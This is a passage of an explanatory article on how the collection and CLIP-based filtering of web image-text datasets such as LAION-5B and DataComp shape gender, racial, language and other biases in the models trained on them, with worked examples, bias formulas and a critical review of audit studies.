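# How the filtering and documentation of image-text datasets such as LAION shape bias in the models trained on them

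## How is a dataset such as LAION-5B made?

An image-text dataset is a collection of images, or links to images, each with a text that is supposed to describe it. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from these pairs what a phrase should look like as a picture, and image-recognition models learn which words fit a photograph. The largest collections hold billions of pairs from the public web, too many for people to look through, so software decides which pairs to keep. LAION-5B, released in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs, is the best-known collection that outside researchers have been able to inspect. LAION, the non-profit that made it, was founded in 2021 by Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, to produce open datasets and models.

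The selection matters for bias because a model learns only from the pairs that are kept. The web already shows some people, places and languages far more often than others, and an automatic filter can widen those gaps, narrow them or leave them unchanged. Researchers can't tell which from the finished dataset alone, because it doesn't include the discarded pairs. Finding out therefore depends largely on what the makers record about each step.

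### From a web page to a row in the dataset

Suppose a repair shop puts a photograph of a red bicycle on its website. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived public web pages since 2008, copies the page during one of its roughly monthly crawls. LAION's software starts from this archive instead of browsing the web for pages itself. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that a recent snapshot in the archive covered around 3 billion pages.

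The software then searches the page's code for image tags with alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to an image. If the shop left the alt-text empty, the software skips the photograph before any filter runs. Alt-text is meant for blind visitors, whose screen readers speak it aloud, but many site owners write it for search engines. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text. Of the images that had it, 10.9% had something useless, such as the word "blank". The dataset's makers still use alt-text as captions, so a caption in LAION-5B may be a careful description, a product code or a string of search keywords.

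A language detector next sorts the alt-text into three bins: English, another language, and no clear language. The last bin holds mostly short texts, such as the names of products and places. These bins later become the three parts of LAION-5B, with 2.32 billion English pairs (known as LAION-2B-en), 2.26 billion pairs in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion pairs with no detectable language.

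The software fetches the pictures only at this stage. LAION ran about 300 cheap rented machines in parallel, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. Many links are dead, and this step can lose a large share of the images. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) tried to download about 40 billion images for a similar collection and obtained 16.8 billion.

LAION then dropped every pair with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with images so large that they might crash the software. It also removed duplicates. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the organisation's announcement of the dataset, explains that the software identified them by comparing web addresses, not pictures. A stock photograph hosted at fifty different addresses can therefore appear in the dataset fifty times. When an English page and a Polish page link to the same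 image file, only one of the two captions is kept.

The bicycle image and its alt-text then go through CLIP filtering, the step that removes most of the material. CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021, scores how similar each image is to its alt-text, and the software deletes every pair that scores below a threshold. Schuhmann and colleagues estimate that this cut about 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion, or roughly one in eight or nine. The announcement includes a warning that the dataset is "uncurated", which is true in the sense that no person went through it, but a model had selected the pairs very strictly.

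The last step is safety filtering. LAION used CLIP's output to remove content that appeared illegal. It kept most sexual or otherwise disturbing material, but gave each pair a probability of containing it so that users of the dataset could decide what to exclude. A classifier flagged about 3% of the images as sexual. Gadre and colleagues instead discarded about 19% of their downloads at this step, partly because their threshold for flagging content was much lower. LAION's lighter filtering let through links to child sexual abuse images, and the organisation withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after an outside researcher found them.

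LAION published the dataset as a table, without the image files. Each row contains the image's address, caption, width and height, the similarity score, and the estimated probabilities that the image is unsafe or has a watermark. No column labels who or what the image shows. The table also omits rejected pairs, so researchers studying bias cannot use it to calculate a group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that a filter keeps. That calculation requires the raw pool, meaning the pairs as they stood before the quality filter.

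A developer downloads the images from the listed addresses and trains a model on them and their captions, usually repeating each pair many times. If the amount of training is fixed, strict filtering gives each remaining pair more weight, because the model trains on it more often. Gadre and colleagues, for example, fix training at 12.8 billion image views, so a model trains once on each pair in a pool of 12.8 billion, but about nine times on each pair in a selection of 1.4 billion.

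### How CLIP scores a pair

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together so that matching images and texts get vectors that point in similar directions.

The training works as a matching game. The software takes a batch of N image-text pairs, computes all the vectors, and compares every image with every text. That gives N × N combinations, of which only N are real pairs. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, there are over a billion combinations and 32,768 right answers. Training then adjusts both networks so that the real pairs score high and the false ones low. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, the quantity that training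 makes as small as possible is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image $i$ out of all the texts in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for text $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities, and the model learns it along with its other parameters.

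The similarity itself is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(\text{image},\text{text})=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $u$ is the image's vector and $v$ is the text's. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. In practice, a score of 0.3 already counts as good, although it corresponds to an angle of more than 72 degrees.

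Training rewards a real pair for scoring higher than the other candidates in its batch, not for reaching a particular score, so nothing pushes the scores towards 1. Small differences are enough. Radford and colleagues let the temperature multiply similarities by up to 100. At that setting, a text that scores 0.30 gets a probability about 150 times that of a text that scores 0.25, since $e^{5}\approx 148$. Because training doesn't reward any particular score, each trained model also has its own scale.

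The same vectors allow zero-shot classification, which means choosing the text label closest to an image without training on that task. To sort photographs into "dog" and "cat", the software computes a vector for each word and picks the one nearer to each photograph's vector. CLIP became famous for this ability, but others used it as a filter, which OpenAI had not intended. Hong and colleagues point out that OpenAI ruled every deployed use of the model out of scope in its documentation.

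### What the thresholds mean in practice

For LAION-400M, its first large dataset, LAION dropped every pair that scored below 0.3 (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021). For LAION-5B, the threshold was 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for everything else. The team chose these thresholds by looking at examples and judging where the matches became poor. Gadre and colleagues instead trained models on selections of various sizes and found that keeping the highest-scoring 30% of the pool worked best, which put the threshold at 0.243 with the larger CLIP model that they used.

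OpenAI released CLIP in several sizes. LAION's English filter used a small one, ViT-B/32, because the larger versions were not yet available when work on LAION-5B began. The 0.243 figure is for a larger version, ViT-L/14. The table applies the three rules, with their real thresholds, to invented scores for four possible captions of the bicycle photograph.

| Caption | ViT-B/32 score | ViT-L/14 score | LAION-400M (B/32, at least 0.3) | LAION-2B-en (B/32, at least 0.28) | DataComp top 30% (L/14, at least 0.243) |
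|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bicycle leaning against a brick wall | 0.34 | 0.30 | kept | kept | kept |
| Second-hand Raleigh, one careful owner | 0.29 | 0.25 | dropped | kept | kept |
| The one Dad rode to work | 0.27 | 0.25 | dropped | dropped | kept |
| IMG_2187.jpg | 0.19 | 0.12 | dropped | dropped | dropped |

The third caption fails LAION's English rule with a score of 0.27 but passes DataComp's with 0.25, because the first score comes from ViT-B/32 and the second from ViT-L/14. Gadre and colleagues ran both models over the same pool and listed the cut-offs. The top 30% begins at 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and at 0.243 with ViT-L/14. A score of 0.266 puts a pair in the top 20% with ViT-L/14, while 0.263 only puts it in the top 40% with ViT-B/32.

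Comparing thresholds alone is therefore misleading, even within LAION-5B. LAION filtered the non-English pairs with a separate, multilingual version of CLIP, using a threshold of 0.26 instead of the 0.28 used for English. Despite the lower threshold, this filter could have been either more lenient or stricter towards other languages. Only pass rates can show which, and a later section reports how unequal these are between groups of people and parts of the world.

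The example also shows that captions do well when they name what is visible. The text about Dad is true, and a family member would think it the better description, but little in the picture supports it. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that a dataset selected by CLIP takes on CLIP's flaws and biases, and that the small version of CLIP they used would let through some bad pairs and throw away some good ones.

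Developers filter despite this because it raises test scores. Gadre and colleagues trained the same model, with the same amount of computation, on different selections from one pool and tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 72.3% with the unfiltered pool, 76.4% with the top 30% by similarity score, and 79.2% when they combined that rule with a second filter, which kept only English-captioned images resembling those in ImageNet. "Quality" in this literature largely means whatever improves such results. Hong and colleagues object that developers who use this definition are judging which data are worth having, while describing the process as removing noise. The objection seems right, at least for the second filter, because it removes pictures unlike those in ImageNet, which may be perfectly good.

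### The main collections and who has used them

OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a private collection of 400 million image-text pairs called WebImageText. Radford and colleagues compiled about 500,000 search queries and searched for pairs whose text contained one of them. They took at most 20,000 pairs per query to keep common subjects from crowding out rare ones. The list of queries began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so an English-language encyclopedia influenced what CLIP learned and, through CLIP, the filters built on it. OpenAI has never released the collection. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most open reproductions of CLIP use LAION's datasets instead.

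LAION-400M was released in 2021 as a public counterpart to WebImageText and is about the same size, with 413 million unique pairs. LAION-5B followed in 2022 and is fourteen times as large. CLIP, which was itself trained on WebImageText, selected the pairs for both substitutes. LAION also published subsets, the most influential of which is LAION-Aesthetics. It contains the images that scored high when a second model predicted how attractive people would find them. This is a further quality filter on top of the CLIP filtering. LAION (2024) replaced the withdrawn LAION-5B with Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs.

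CommonPool and DataComp-1B come from the DataComp project, a research competition in which participants use a fixed training method and compete to select better data. CommonPool contains 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl. The organisers filtered it for safety and removed images that also occur in the project's tests, but applied no quality filter. DataComp-1B, the dataset behind the 79.2% result, is the best selection the organisers found and contains 1.4 billion pairs. Because both datasets are public, researchers can compare the data before and after filtering, and CommonPool has become the natural choice for studying what filters exclude.

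*PaLI* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes WebLI, a private Google dataset, as 10 billion images with 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages. The researchers kept the top-scoring 10%, about a billion examples, to train PaLI, a model that answers questions about pictures and writes captions for them. Google's researchers have also trained CLIP-style models on WebLI to study bias and published the results, but outsiders cannot check the data.

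The training data of the 2022 image generators is fairly well documented. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-2B-en, a high-resolution subset of LAION-5B, and LAION-Aesthetics. Google's Imagen used part of LAION-400M, and Hong and colleagues list Midjourney among the generators trained on CLIP-filtered data. These datasets also influence other kinds of models, because developers reuse the image encoders from CLIP-style models. In *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) describes such encoders as an attractive way to feed images into a language model.

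The public knows much less about current models. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) note in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that developers have grown cautious about disclosing their training data, possibly because LAION and its users have faced so much scrutiny. For example, the documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, describes its data only in general terms such as "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". In 2024, LAION also criticized the lack of disclosure for closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for models such as Llama and Mistral, whose weights anyone can download but whose training data are undisclosed. Nobody outside these companies can tell how much today's systems still depend on LAION's links or on similar filters. Findings about LAION and DataComp can be applied confidently to models trained on those datasets,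 but applying them to newer systems is only an informed guess.

### Two measures of bias

Calling a dataset "biased" can mean quite different things. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two of these meanings and gives a formula for each.

Representation bias concerns how often a group appears. Let $s_k$ be 1 if an example shows group $k$ and 0 if it does not, so that its average over the dataset, $\mathbb{E}[s_k]$, is the group's share. Let $\pi_k$ be the share that the group ought to have. Then

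$$\text{representation bias}=\max_k\,\bigl|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}[s_k]\bigr|$$

Representation bias is the largest gap between any group's actual share and its target share. If 1,000 pictures of one person each include 800 of perceived men and 200 of perceived women, and the target is 50% each, both gaps are 0.3, so the representation bias is 0.3. "Perceived" means that a person or a classifier assigned the label from appearance, so it may differ from how the people in the pictures identify themselves.

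People have to choose the target, because no measurement can determine it. Someone who wants the data to mirror a profession in which 80% of workers are men would find no representation bias in the same 1,000 pictures. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave the target open for this reason. A reported figure means little unless the reader knows the target.

Association bias concerns what a group appears with. Let $y_r$ be 1 if an example involves concept $r$, for instance an occupation. Then

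$$\text{association bias}=\max_{k,r}\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=0]\bigr|$$

Association bias is the largest difference, over all groups and concepts, between how often a concept occurs with a group and how often it occurs without that group. Suppose the word "engineer" appears in the captions of 80 of 800 images of men and 4 of 200 images of women. The rates are 10% and 2%, so the association bias for this one occupation is 0.08.

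The two measures can change independently, so balancing the number of men and women in a dataset may not reduce its association bias. Deleting 600 of the men at random leaves 200 men and 200 women, which lowers the representation bias from 0.3 to zero. About 20 of the remaining men are engineers, still 10%, so the association bias stays about the same.

The second formula also has a weakness, because it measures differences and ignores ratios. If an occupation occurs with 0.5% of men and 0.1% of women, the ratio is five to one, as it was for the engineers, but the result is only 0.004. The formula can therefore give a small result for a strong stereotype about a rare concept.

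Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also define both measures for models, using the probabilities that a model assigns instead of the counts in the data, so a model can be compared with its training data. If the association bias between engineers and men is 0.08 in the captions and 0.12 in a model trained on them, the model is more skewed than its data. Researchers call this bias amplification.

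## Who appears in the data, and with what descriptions?

LAION released LAION-400M in 2021 with a search page that let anyone type a phrase and see matching pictures from the dataset. Users soon complained that harmless phrases brought up pornography. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) checked this by searching for about two dozen words and phrases, most of them ordinary. "Big", "Asian", "Nigerian", "Aunty" and "Abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") all returned pictures from pornographic websites. Some results showed rape, and others were doctored photographs of famous women.

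### What a search can find

The search results were a poor measure of what the dataset contained, because the search page ranked pictures by CLIP's similarity scores. If CLIP links the word "Latina" to pornography, pornographic pictures come up first even when they are rare among the pictures with that word in the caption. Birhane and colleagues recognised this problem, so they downloaded the dataset's table and selected every image-text pair whose caption contained a given word. They then counted how many of these pairs also had one of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex" or "hot", in the caption or the web address.

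| Word in the caption | Pairs | Pairs with one of the seven terms | Of these, pairs that LAION's software had marked as sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (a word for South Asian people and culture) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 (1.4%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 (8.6%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 (9.9%) |

The last column could mean that LAION's software missed most of the pornography or that the list of seven terms caught too much, and probably both are true. "Hot" occurs in many innocent captions, and a plain text search also finds it inside "photo". The audit gives no figures for comparable words about men or for captions in general, so although it shows that the dataset contains a lot of this material, it doesn't show how much more often the material involves women.

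Birhane and colleagues trace the problem to how pornographic sites write alt-text to attract search engines, which means words such as "mom", "sister" and "nun" end up attached to explicit images. They also found ordinary pictures of schoolgirls with captions full of terms that paedophiles search for. A filter that examines only the image would let those pairs through.

"Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes" also reports a test of captions on CLIP. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, while a caption that called Collins "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. With LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3, the software would delete the accurate caption and keep the sexist one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second caption also mentions the smile and the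 orange jumpsuit, and naming visible details tends to raise the score.

### Labelling 200 million people

A search can prove that something is in a dataset, but researchers have to label the people in it to find out what share belong to each group. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the people in the 376 million image-text pairs they had been able to download by September 2022.

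The researchers first ran an object detector, YOLO11, which drew a box around each person it found, 277 million in all. They discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer matched human ones reliably below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images, so a little over a quarter of the dataset's images show someone large enough to label. One annotator checked 200 images and judged the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% the detector missed somebody.

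The researchers next needed labeled examples to train a gender classifier. Three multimodal models, which can answer questions about pictures, each sorted 3 million boxes into male, female, mixed and unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 of these boxes, and the three models had agreed on almost all of them. They trained a small CLIP-style model on most of these examples and ran it on all 199.9 million boxes.

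This classifier was correct on 97.2% of the held-out test examples. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the test examples were also ones on which the three models had agreed, and such examples tend to be easy. On two other datasets labeled by people, it was 95% and 90% accurate. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the 90% partly to mistakes in the human labels.

For race and ethnicity, they used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. For each category, they gathered a million boxes from images whose captions contained a related word, such as the name of a country. They kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. They kept 33.5% of the boxes in the Black category but only 2.7% in the Latino category. The classifier therefore learned "Latino" from the few pictures of people whose appearance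 led all three models to choose that category.

In the finished labels, 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Men make up about 55% of the boxes with a clear gender. If the target is equal numbers of men and women, the representation bias is about 0.05, which is modest for a dataset that nobody tried to balance. Only 17% of the images with people show men and women together, so a model can associate the words in most of their captions with one gender.

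The racial imbalance is larger. The classifier labelled the people in about 28% of the boxes White, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. It labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear", so White people are a majority of those who received a racial label. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar composition in CC12M, a separate web collection of 12 million pairs, with an even larger share of White people. All these figures describe the filtered data, not the web itself.

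Country names in the captions show a similar imbalance. Among images that show people, 603,457 have captions that name the United States and 601,939 have captions that name India, although India has more than four times the population. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia are also named less often than their populations would suggest. China is the most frequently named country overall, but fewer than a quarter of those images show a person, and some of the captions may refer to porcelain rather than the country.

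### Crime words and the tone of captions

Girrbach and colleagues then examined who appears in images with captions about crime. They listed 63 words, including "thief", "terrorist", "fraud" and "arrest", and collected every image whose alt-text contained at least one. After excluding images with unclear or mixed labels, they compared each group's share of this collection with its share of the dataset. A group that makes up 10% of the dataset and 15% of the crime-word images would have a change of +50%.

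| Perceived group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people are about three times as common in images whose captions contain crime-related words as in the dataset overall. The captions don't necessarily call them criminals, because a caption applies to the whole image, and the people in it may be police officers, lawyers, victims or actors. Some of the words are also ambiguous. For example, "battery" can mean a crime or a part of a phone.

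The measure also doesn't show whether the captions are fair. Men commit more crimes than women, so accurate news captions would also associate crime with men. But CLIP is trained only on image-caption pairs, without this background, so even an accurate caption about a war or a trial can help a model associate a group's appearance with crime.

The tone of the captions also differs by gender and race. The researchers used VADER, a program that scores a text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) based on its emotional words, and left out captions that scored zero. Of the rest, 33% of captions for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Among racial groups, captions for Middle Eastern people had the highest negative share, at 40%, and an average score of 0.03. Captions for White and Southeast Asian people had the highest average scores, at about 0.11. The difference between men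 and women also appeared with a second program, which was trained on examples instead of using a word list.

These friendlier captions for women are consistent with the pornography that Birhane and colleagues found, because an average can hide a minority of degrading captions among many cheerful ones. When Girrbach and colleagues applied a hate-speech classifier, images of women had more hateful captions than images of men, and many of the high scores came from sexual content. The classifier's makers had trained it to detect hatred of women and immigrants, so it isn't a neutral way to compare the genders.

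Girrbach and colleagues had a multimodal model describe each of the 200 million people and searched the descriptions for topics that were unusually common in each group. For Black men these included basketball and football, and for Middle Eastern men Islam, weapons and the military. The topics for White people included pregnancy, ageing and men's health, which concern people everywhere. The researchers take this as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. This evidence is weaker than the crime-word counts, because a model wrote the descriptions and CLIP never trained on them. The lists also contain odd results, such as volcanic eruptions for Black women.

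### Faces in LAION-5B

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, studied the cleaned, re-released version of the larger dataset. They sampled about a million links, half from the English part and half from the multilingual part, and managed to download 464,161 images. They found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels in these images, and estimated each person's age, gender and race with two widely used programs, FairFace and DeepFace.

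FairFace and DeepFace both labelled more faces male than female, with ages concentrated between 20 and 39. They labelled 50 to 60% of the faces White, about twice the 28% that Girrbach and colleagues reported for LAION-400M. Most of that difference probably arises because the two programs assign a race to every face, whereas Girrbach and colleagues labelled whole bodies, some turned away or partly hidden, and allowed the answer "unclear". When the "unclear" cases are excluded, more than half of the people in LAION-400M are labelled White as well.

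Adding captions in other languages did little to balance the data. The multilingual part has slightly more racial diversity and more older people than the English part, but men outnumber women by a wider margin.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also measured which characteristics occur together. They used a statistic called Ducher's Z, which is 0 when two characteristics are independent and 1 when they overlap as much as possible. For a positive association, the formula is

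$$Z=\frac{p_{gy}-p_g\,p_y}{\min(p_g,p_y)-p_g\,p_y}$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of faces in a group, $p_y$ is the share with some other characteristic, and $p_{gy}$ is the share with both. A corresponding formula gives values down to −1 for pairs that occur together less often than they would by chance.

Women in their twenties had a score of 0.35, so women appear at that age much more often than chance would predict. In FairFace's age estimates, women are overrepresented below 30 and men above it. In DeepFace's estimates, which tend to be higher, the dividing line is 40. Middle-aged and older women are scarce in both sets of estimates.

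The researchers also ran a program that recognises facial expressions. The pairing of men with anger scored 0.42, and the pairing of women with happiness scored 0.19. If men make up 60% of all faces, a score of 0.42 means that about 77% of the angry faces are men's.

### How far can the labels be trusted?

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report a margin of error of about half a percentage point. This covers only sampling error, and errors in the labels can be much larger. FairFace labeled 57 to 61% of the faces as men, while DeepFace labeled more than 70% of the same faces as men.

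DeepFace is probably the one that is wrong. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested both programs on portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection. FairFace classified gender correctly in 97.0% of them and DeepFace in 81.5%. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), which used computer-generated faces, shows that DeepFace's mistakes are mainly on women. DeepFace correctly classified at least 98.5% of the men. Of the women that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated, it correctly classified 68.7% of those meant to look happy and only 11.3% of those meant to look unhappy.

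Errors of this kind are large enough to explain the disagreement. Suppose 59% of the faces in LAION-5B are men's, as FairFace estimates. If DeepFace recognises 98.5% of the men but misclassifies 31% of the women as men, it will report a male share of 71%. Every method finds a male majority, but a share between 55% and 61% is more believable than one above 70%.

The same weakness casts doubt on DeepFace's finding that LAION-5B contains fewer Black women than expected. FairFace found slightly more than expected. In *My Kind of Woman* (2024), DeepFace's error rate reached 86% for Black women in a set of images classed as unattractive. DeepFace may have found a shortage largely because it labelled Black women as men, so the shortage isn't established. Both programs do find fewer Middle Eastern women than expected.

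DeepFace tends to misclassify unhappy women as men, which could also exaggerate the association between men and anger. But the score of 0.42 comes from FairFace, which makes this error less. Wei and colleagues found that FairFace correctly classified at least 97% of generated faces of each gender, for each of six intended emotions. The direction of the association therefore looks sound, but its exact size is less certain because the expression program was only 66.4% accurate on its own standard test.

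Race is harder to label than gender, for people as well as for software. Two annotators labelled 648 of the people in Girrbach and colleagues' data, and the researchers compared their answers using Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.654 between the two annotators and averaged 0.638 between an annotator and the classifier. The classifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a good result for the software. But the annotators' disagreement also shows how uncertain the categories are. If the eight possible labels (the seven categories and "unclear") were equally common, a kappa of 0.654 would mean that the annotators agreed about 70% of the time.

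In a test by Wei and colleagues, 19 raters correctly identified 89 to 97% of White, Black and Asian faces, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The finding that White people are the largest group is therefore reliable. Their true share may be higher than 28%, because Girrbach and colleagues' classifier labelled them "unclear" more often than members of other groups. The exact shares of the smaller groups are much less reliable. For example, FairFace labelled more people in LAION-5B as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did.

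The crime-word results are more reliable than the uncertain racial labels might suggest. If the classifier confused racial groups at random, each group would include some members of the others, making the differences between their crime-word rates look smaller than they really are.

The classifier's mistakes could create a false difference only if they depended on what the picture shows. For instance, it might label people Middle Eastern partly because they are wearing combat clothing, which is plausible because it learned the category partly from images whose captions named countries such as Iraq and Syria. The increases for men and Black people are therefore well supported. The increase for Middle Eastern people is probably real, but the 206% figure is less certain.

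All these classifiers sort people into men and women, so non-binary people are either mislabeled or counted as unclear, and better accuracy would not fix this. Girrbach and colleagues used two genders because appearance rarely reveals a non-binary identity. In one dataset that gave human annotators a non-binary option, they chose it for fewer than 1% of people. The researchers acknowledge that their choice contributes to the erasure of non-binary people, and that labels based on appearance can misgender anyone.

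Captions sometimes state identities that these labels miss. *SoUnD Framework* (2023) reports that many of the most common topics accompanying terms for sexual identities in LAION-400M's captions were sexual. The top topic for "heterosexuality" was "LGBT Porn". The term "transsexual", which many people consider derogatory, was also strongly associated with sexual topics. A model trained on these captions can learn to connect such identities with pornography.

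## Which people and places do quality filters remove?

The audits of LAION-400M and LAION-5B counted people whose pictures had already passed a CLIP filter, so they can't show how much the filter contributed to the imbalances. Hong and colleagues could check this because they used CommonPool, which still contains the pairs that a CLIP filter would delete. They took its smallest version, with 12.8 million pairs, and kept the 30% (3.84 million) with the highest CLIP ViT-L/14 scores, as the DataComp team had done. Any group with a pass rate below 30% therefore makes up a smaller share of the filtered data than of the original pool. CommonPool's makers had already run their safety filter, so the audit measures only what the CLIP filter removes after that.

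### Faces

Hong and colleagues ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis program, on 100,000 of the images. It detected faces in about 18,000, and the researchers used the 11,000 that had exactly one face. Male-labelled images outnumbered female-labelled ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. The pass rate was about 3.8 percentage points higher for male-labelled images.

These three figures are enough to work out both pass rates. Let $R$ be the number of male-labelled images for each female-labelled one, and let $p_m$ and $p_f$ be the pass rates for men and women. Then

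$$R_{\text{after}}=R_{\text{before}}\times\frac{p_m}{p_f}$$

The filter keeps about 29% of the images of men and 25% of the images of women, or in round numbers 1,850 of 6,460 and 1,130 of 4,540. The ratio of men's images to women's rises from 1.421 in the raw pool to 1.639 after filtering, so images of men pass at about 1.153 times the rate of images of women. The two percentages follow from that figure and the 3.8-point difference between the pass rates.

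The filter deletes almost three quarters of these images and lowers women's share from 41.3% to 37.9%. Measured against an equal split, the representation bias rises from 0.087 to 0.121. That is a modest change for such heavy filtering, and the jump from 42.1% to 63.9% makes it sound larger than it is, but it adds to an existing imbalance. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that a filter removes an under-represented group at a higher rate than a well-represented one.

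The researchers repeated the test with a second way of labelling faces. They computed CLIP vectors for portraits in the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own gender and race. They assigned a gender to a CommonPool face only if its seven nearest portraits all had the same gender label. By this method, 608 of 2,444 women's images (24.9%) and 847 of 3,070 men's images (27.6%) passed. The 2.7-point gap has a sampling error of about ±2.3 points, so this test is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

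The gap also depends on age. Under 20, girls and young women were more common in the raw pool than boys and young men, and they passed the filter more often. The reverse was true above 20. The filter therefore removes older women and younger men at higher rates, which fits the shortage of older women that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found in LAION-5B.

Race doesn't follow the same pattern. Hong and colleagues labelled faces by race using the five nearest portraits. Black-labelled faces passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian ones, even though 66.8% of the faces in the raw pool were labelled White. The pass rate was 35% for Black men and 29% for Black women, which was still higher than the rate for women overall. The labels are imperfect, since the method identified only 65% of Latina women correctly in a test on other portraits, but that can't easily explain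 why Black faces had the highest pass rate. Exclusion amplification therefore can't be assumed for every minority and needs to be measured for each group.

The low pass rate for Asian faces may come partly from their captions. Pictures of Asian people probably have Chinese, Japanese or Korean captions more often than other pictures do, and the CLIP filter gives such captions low scores whoever is in the image. Hong and colleagues didn't compare faces with English captions only, so this explanation is a guess. A high pass rate isn't necessarily good for a group. In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues found Black people over-represented among images with crime words in their captions.

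### Words in captions

Hong and colleagues also searched the captions for words that name an identity. Captions with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. An earlier audit found the same pattern in C4, a large collection of web text, where a list of banned words caused it. CLIP has no such list, and OpenAI didn't train it to detect offensive content.

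One likely reason is that a photograph rarely shows anyone's sexual orientation. As the bicycle example showed, captions score well when they name what is visible. CLIP can match "woman" to a picture, and 61% of captions with "woman" or "women" passed, twice the overall rate. The pass rate for women's faces can still be low because most pictures of women have captions without those words, and many of those captions aren't in English. But visibility probably doesn't fully explain the result for the LGBTQ+ words, since religion is often invisible too.

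Hong and colleagues also looked at combinations of identity words. Captions with Latino or Asian identity words passed more often when they also mentioned women than when they mentioned men, while captions with "European" passed more often when they mentioned men. Hong and colleagues connect this pattern with the sexualised portrayal of Latina and Asian women in American media. The evidence is weak, because they included combinations with as few as ten captions, where a single caption changes the pass rate by ten percentage points.

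Hong and colleagues also listed the common words whose pass rates differed most between captions about women and captions about men. Captions containing "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed more often when they were about women, while those containing "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often when they were about men. They take this as a sign that CLIP gives higher scores to stereotypical pairings. Some of these differences may be real, but chance probably put some words on the lists, which also include "Texas", "comfortable" and "tall". The researchers picked the 20 largest gaps in each direction, and a word needed only about 100 captions to qualify.

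Captions that named well-paid or prestigious jobs passed filtering slightly less often than others, whereas an earlier audit of text filters found the opposite.

### Languages, countries and websites

Pass rates differ much more between languages than between faces. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, a language detector classified 35.5% as English, and 48% of these passed the filter. Since the overall pass rate is 30%, captions in all other languages together must have passed at about 20%. Filtering therefore raises the English share of captions from 35.5% to about 57%. When Gadre and colleagues built DataComp, they noted that CLIP filtering "implicitly does some English filtering".

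OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. The training data paired the word "guitar" with many pictures of guitars but included few examples of the Thai or Korean word. CLIP can therefore give an accurate Thai caption a vector that has little to do with the photograph, and the pair gets a low score.

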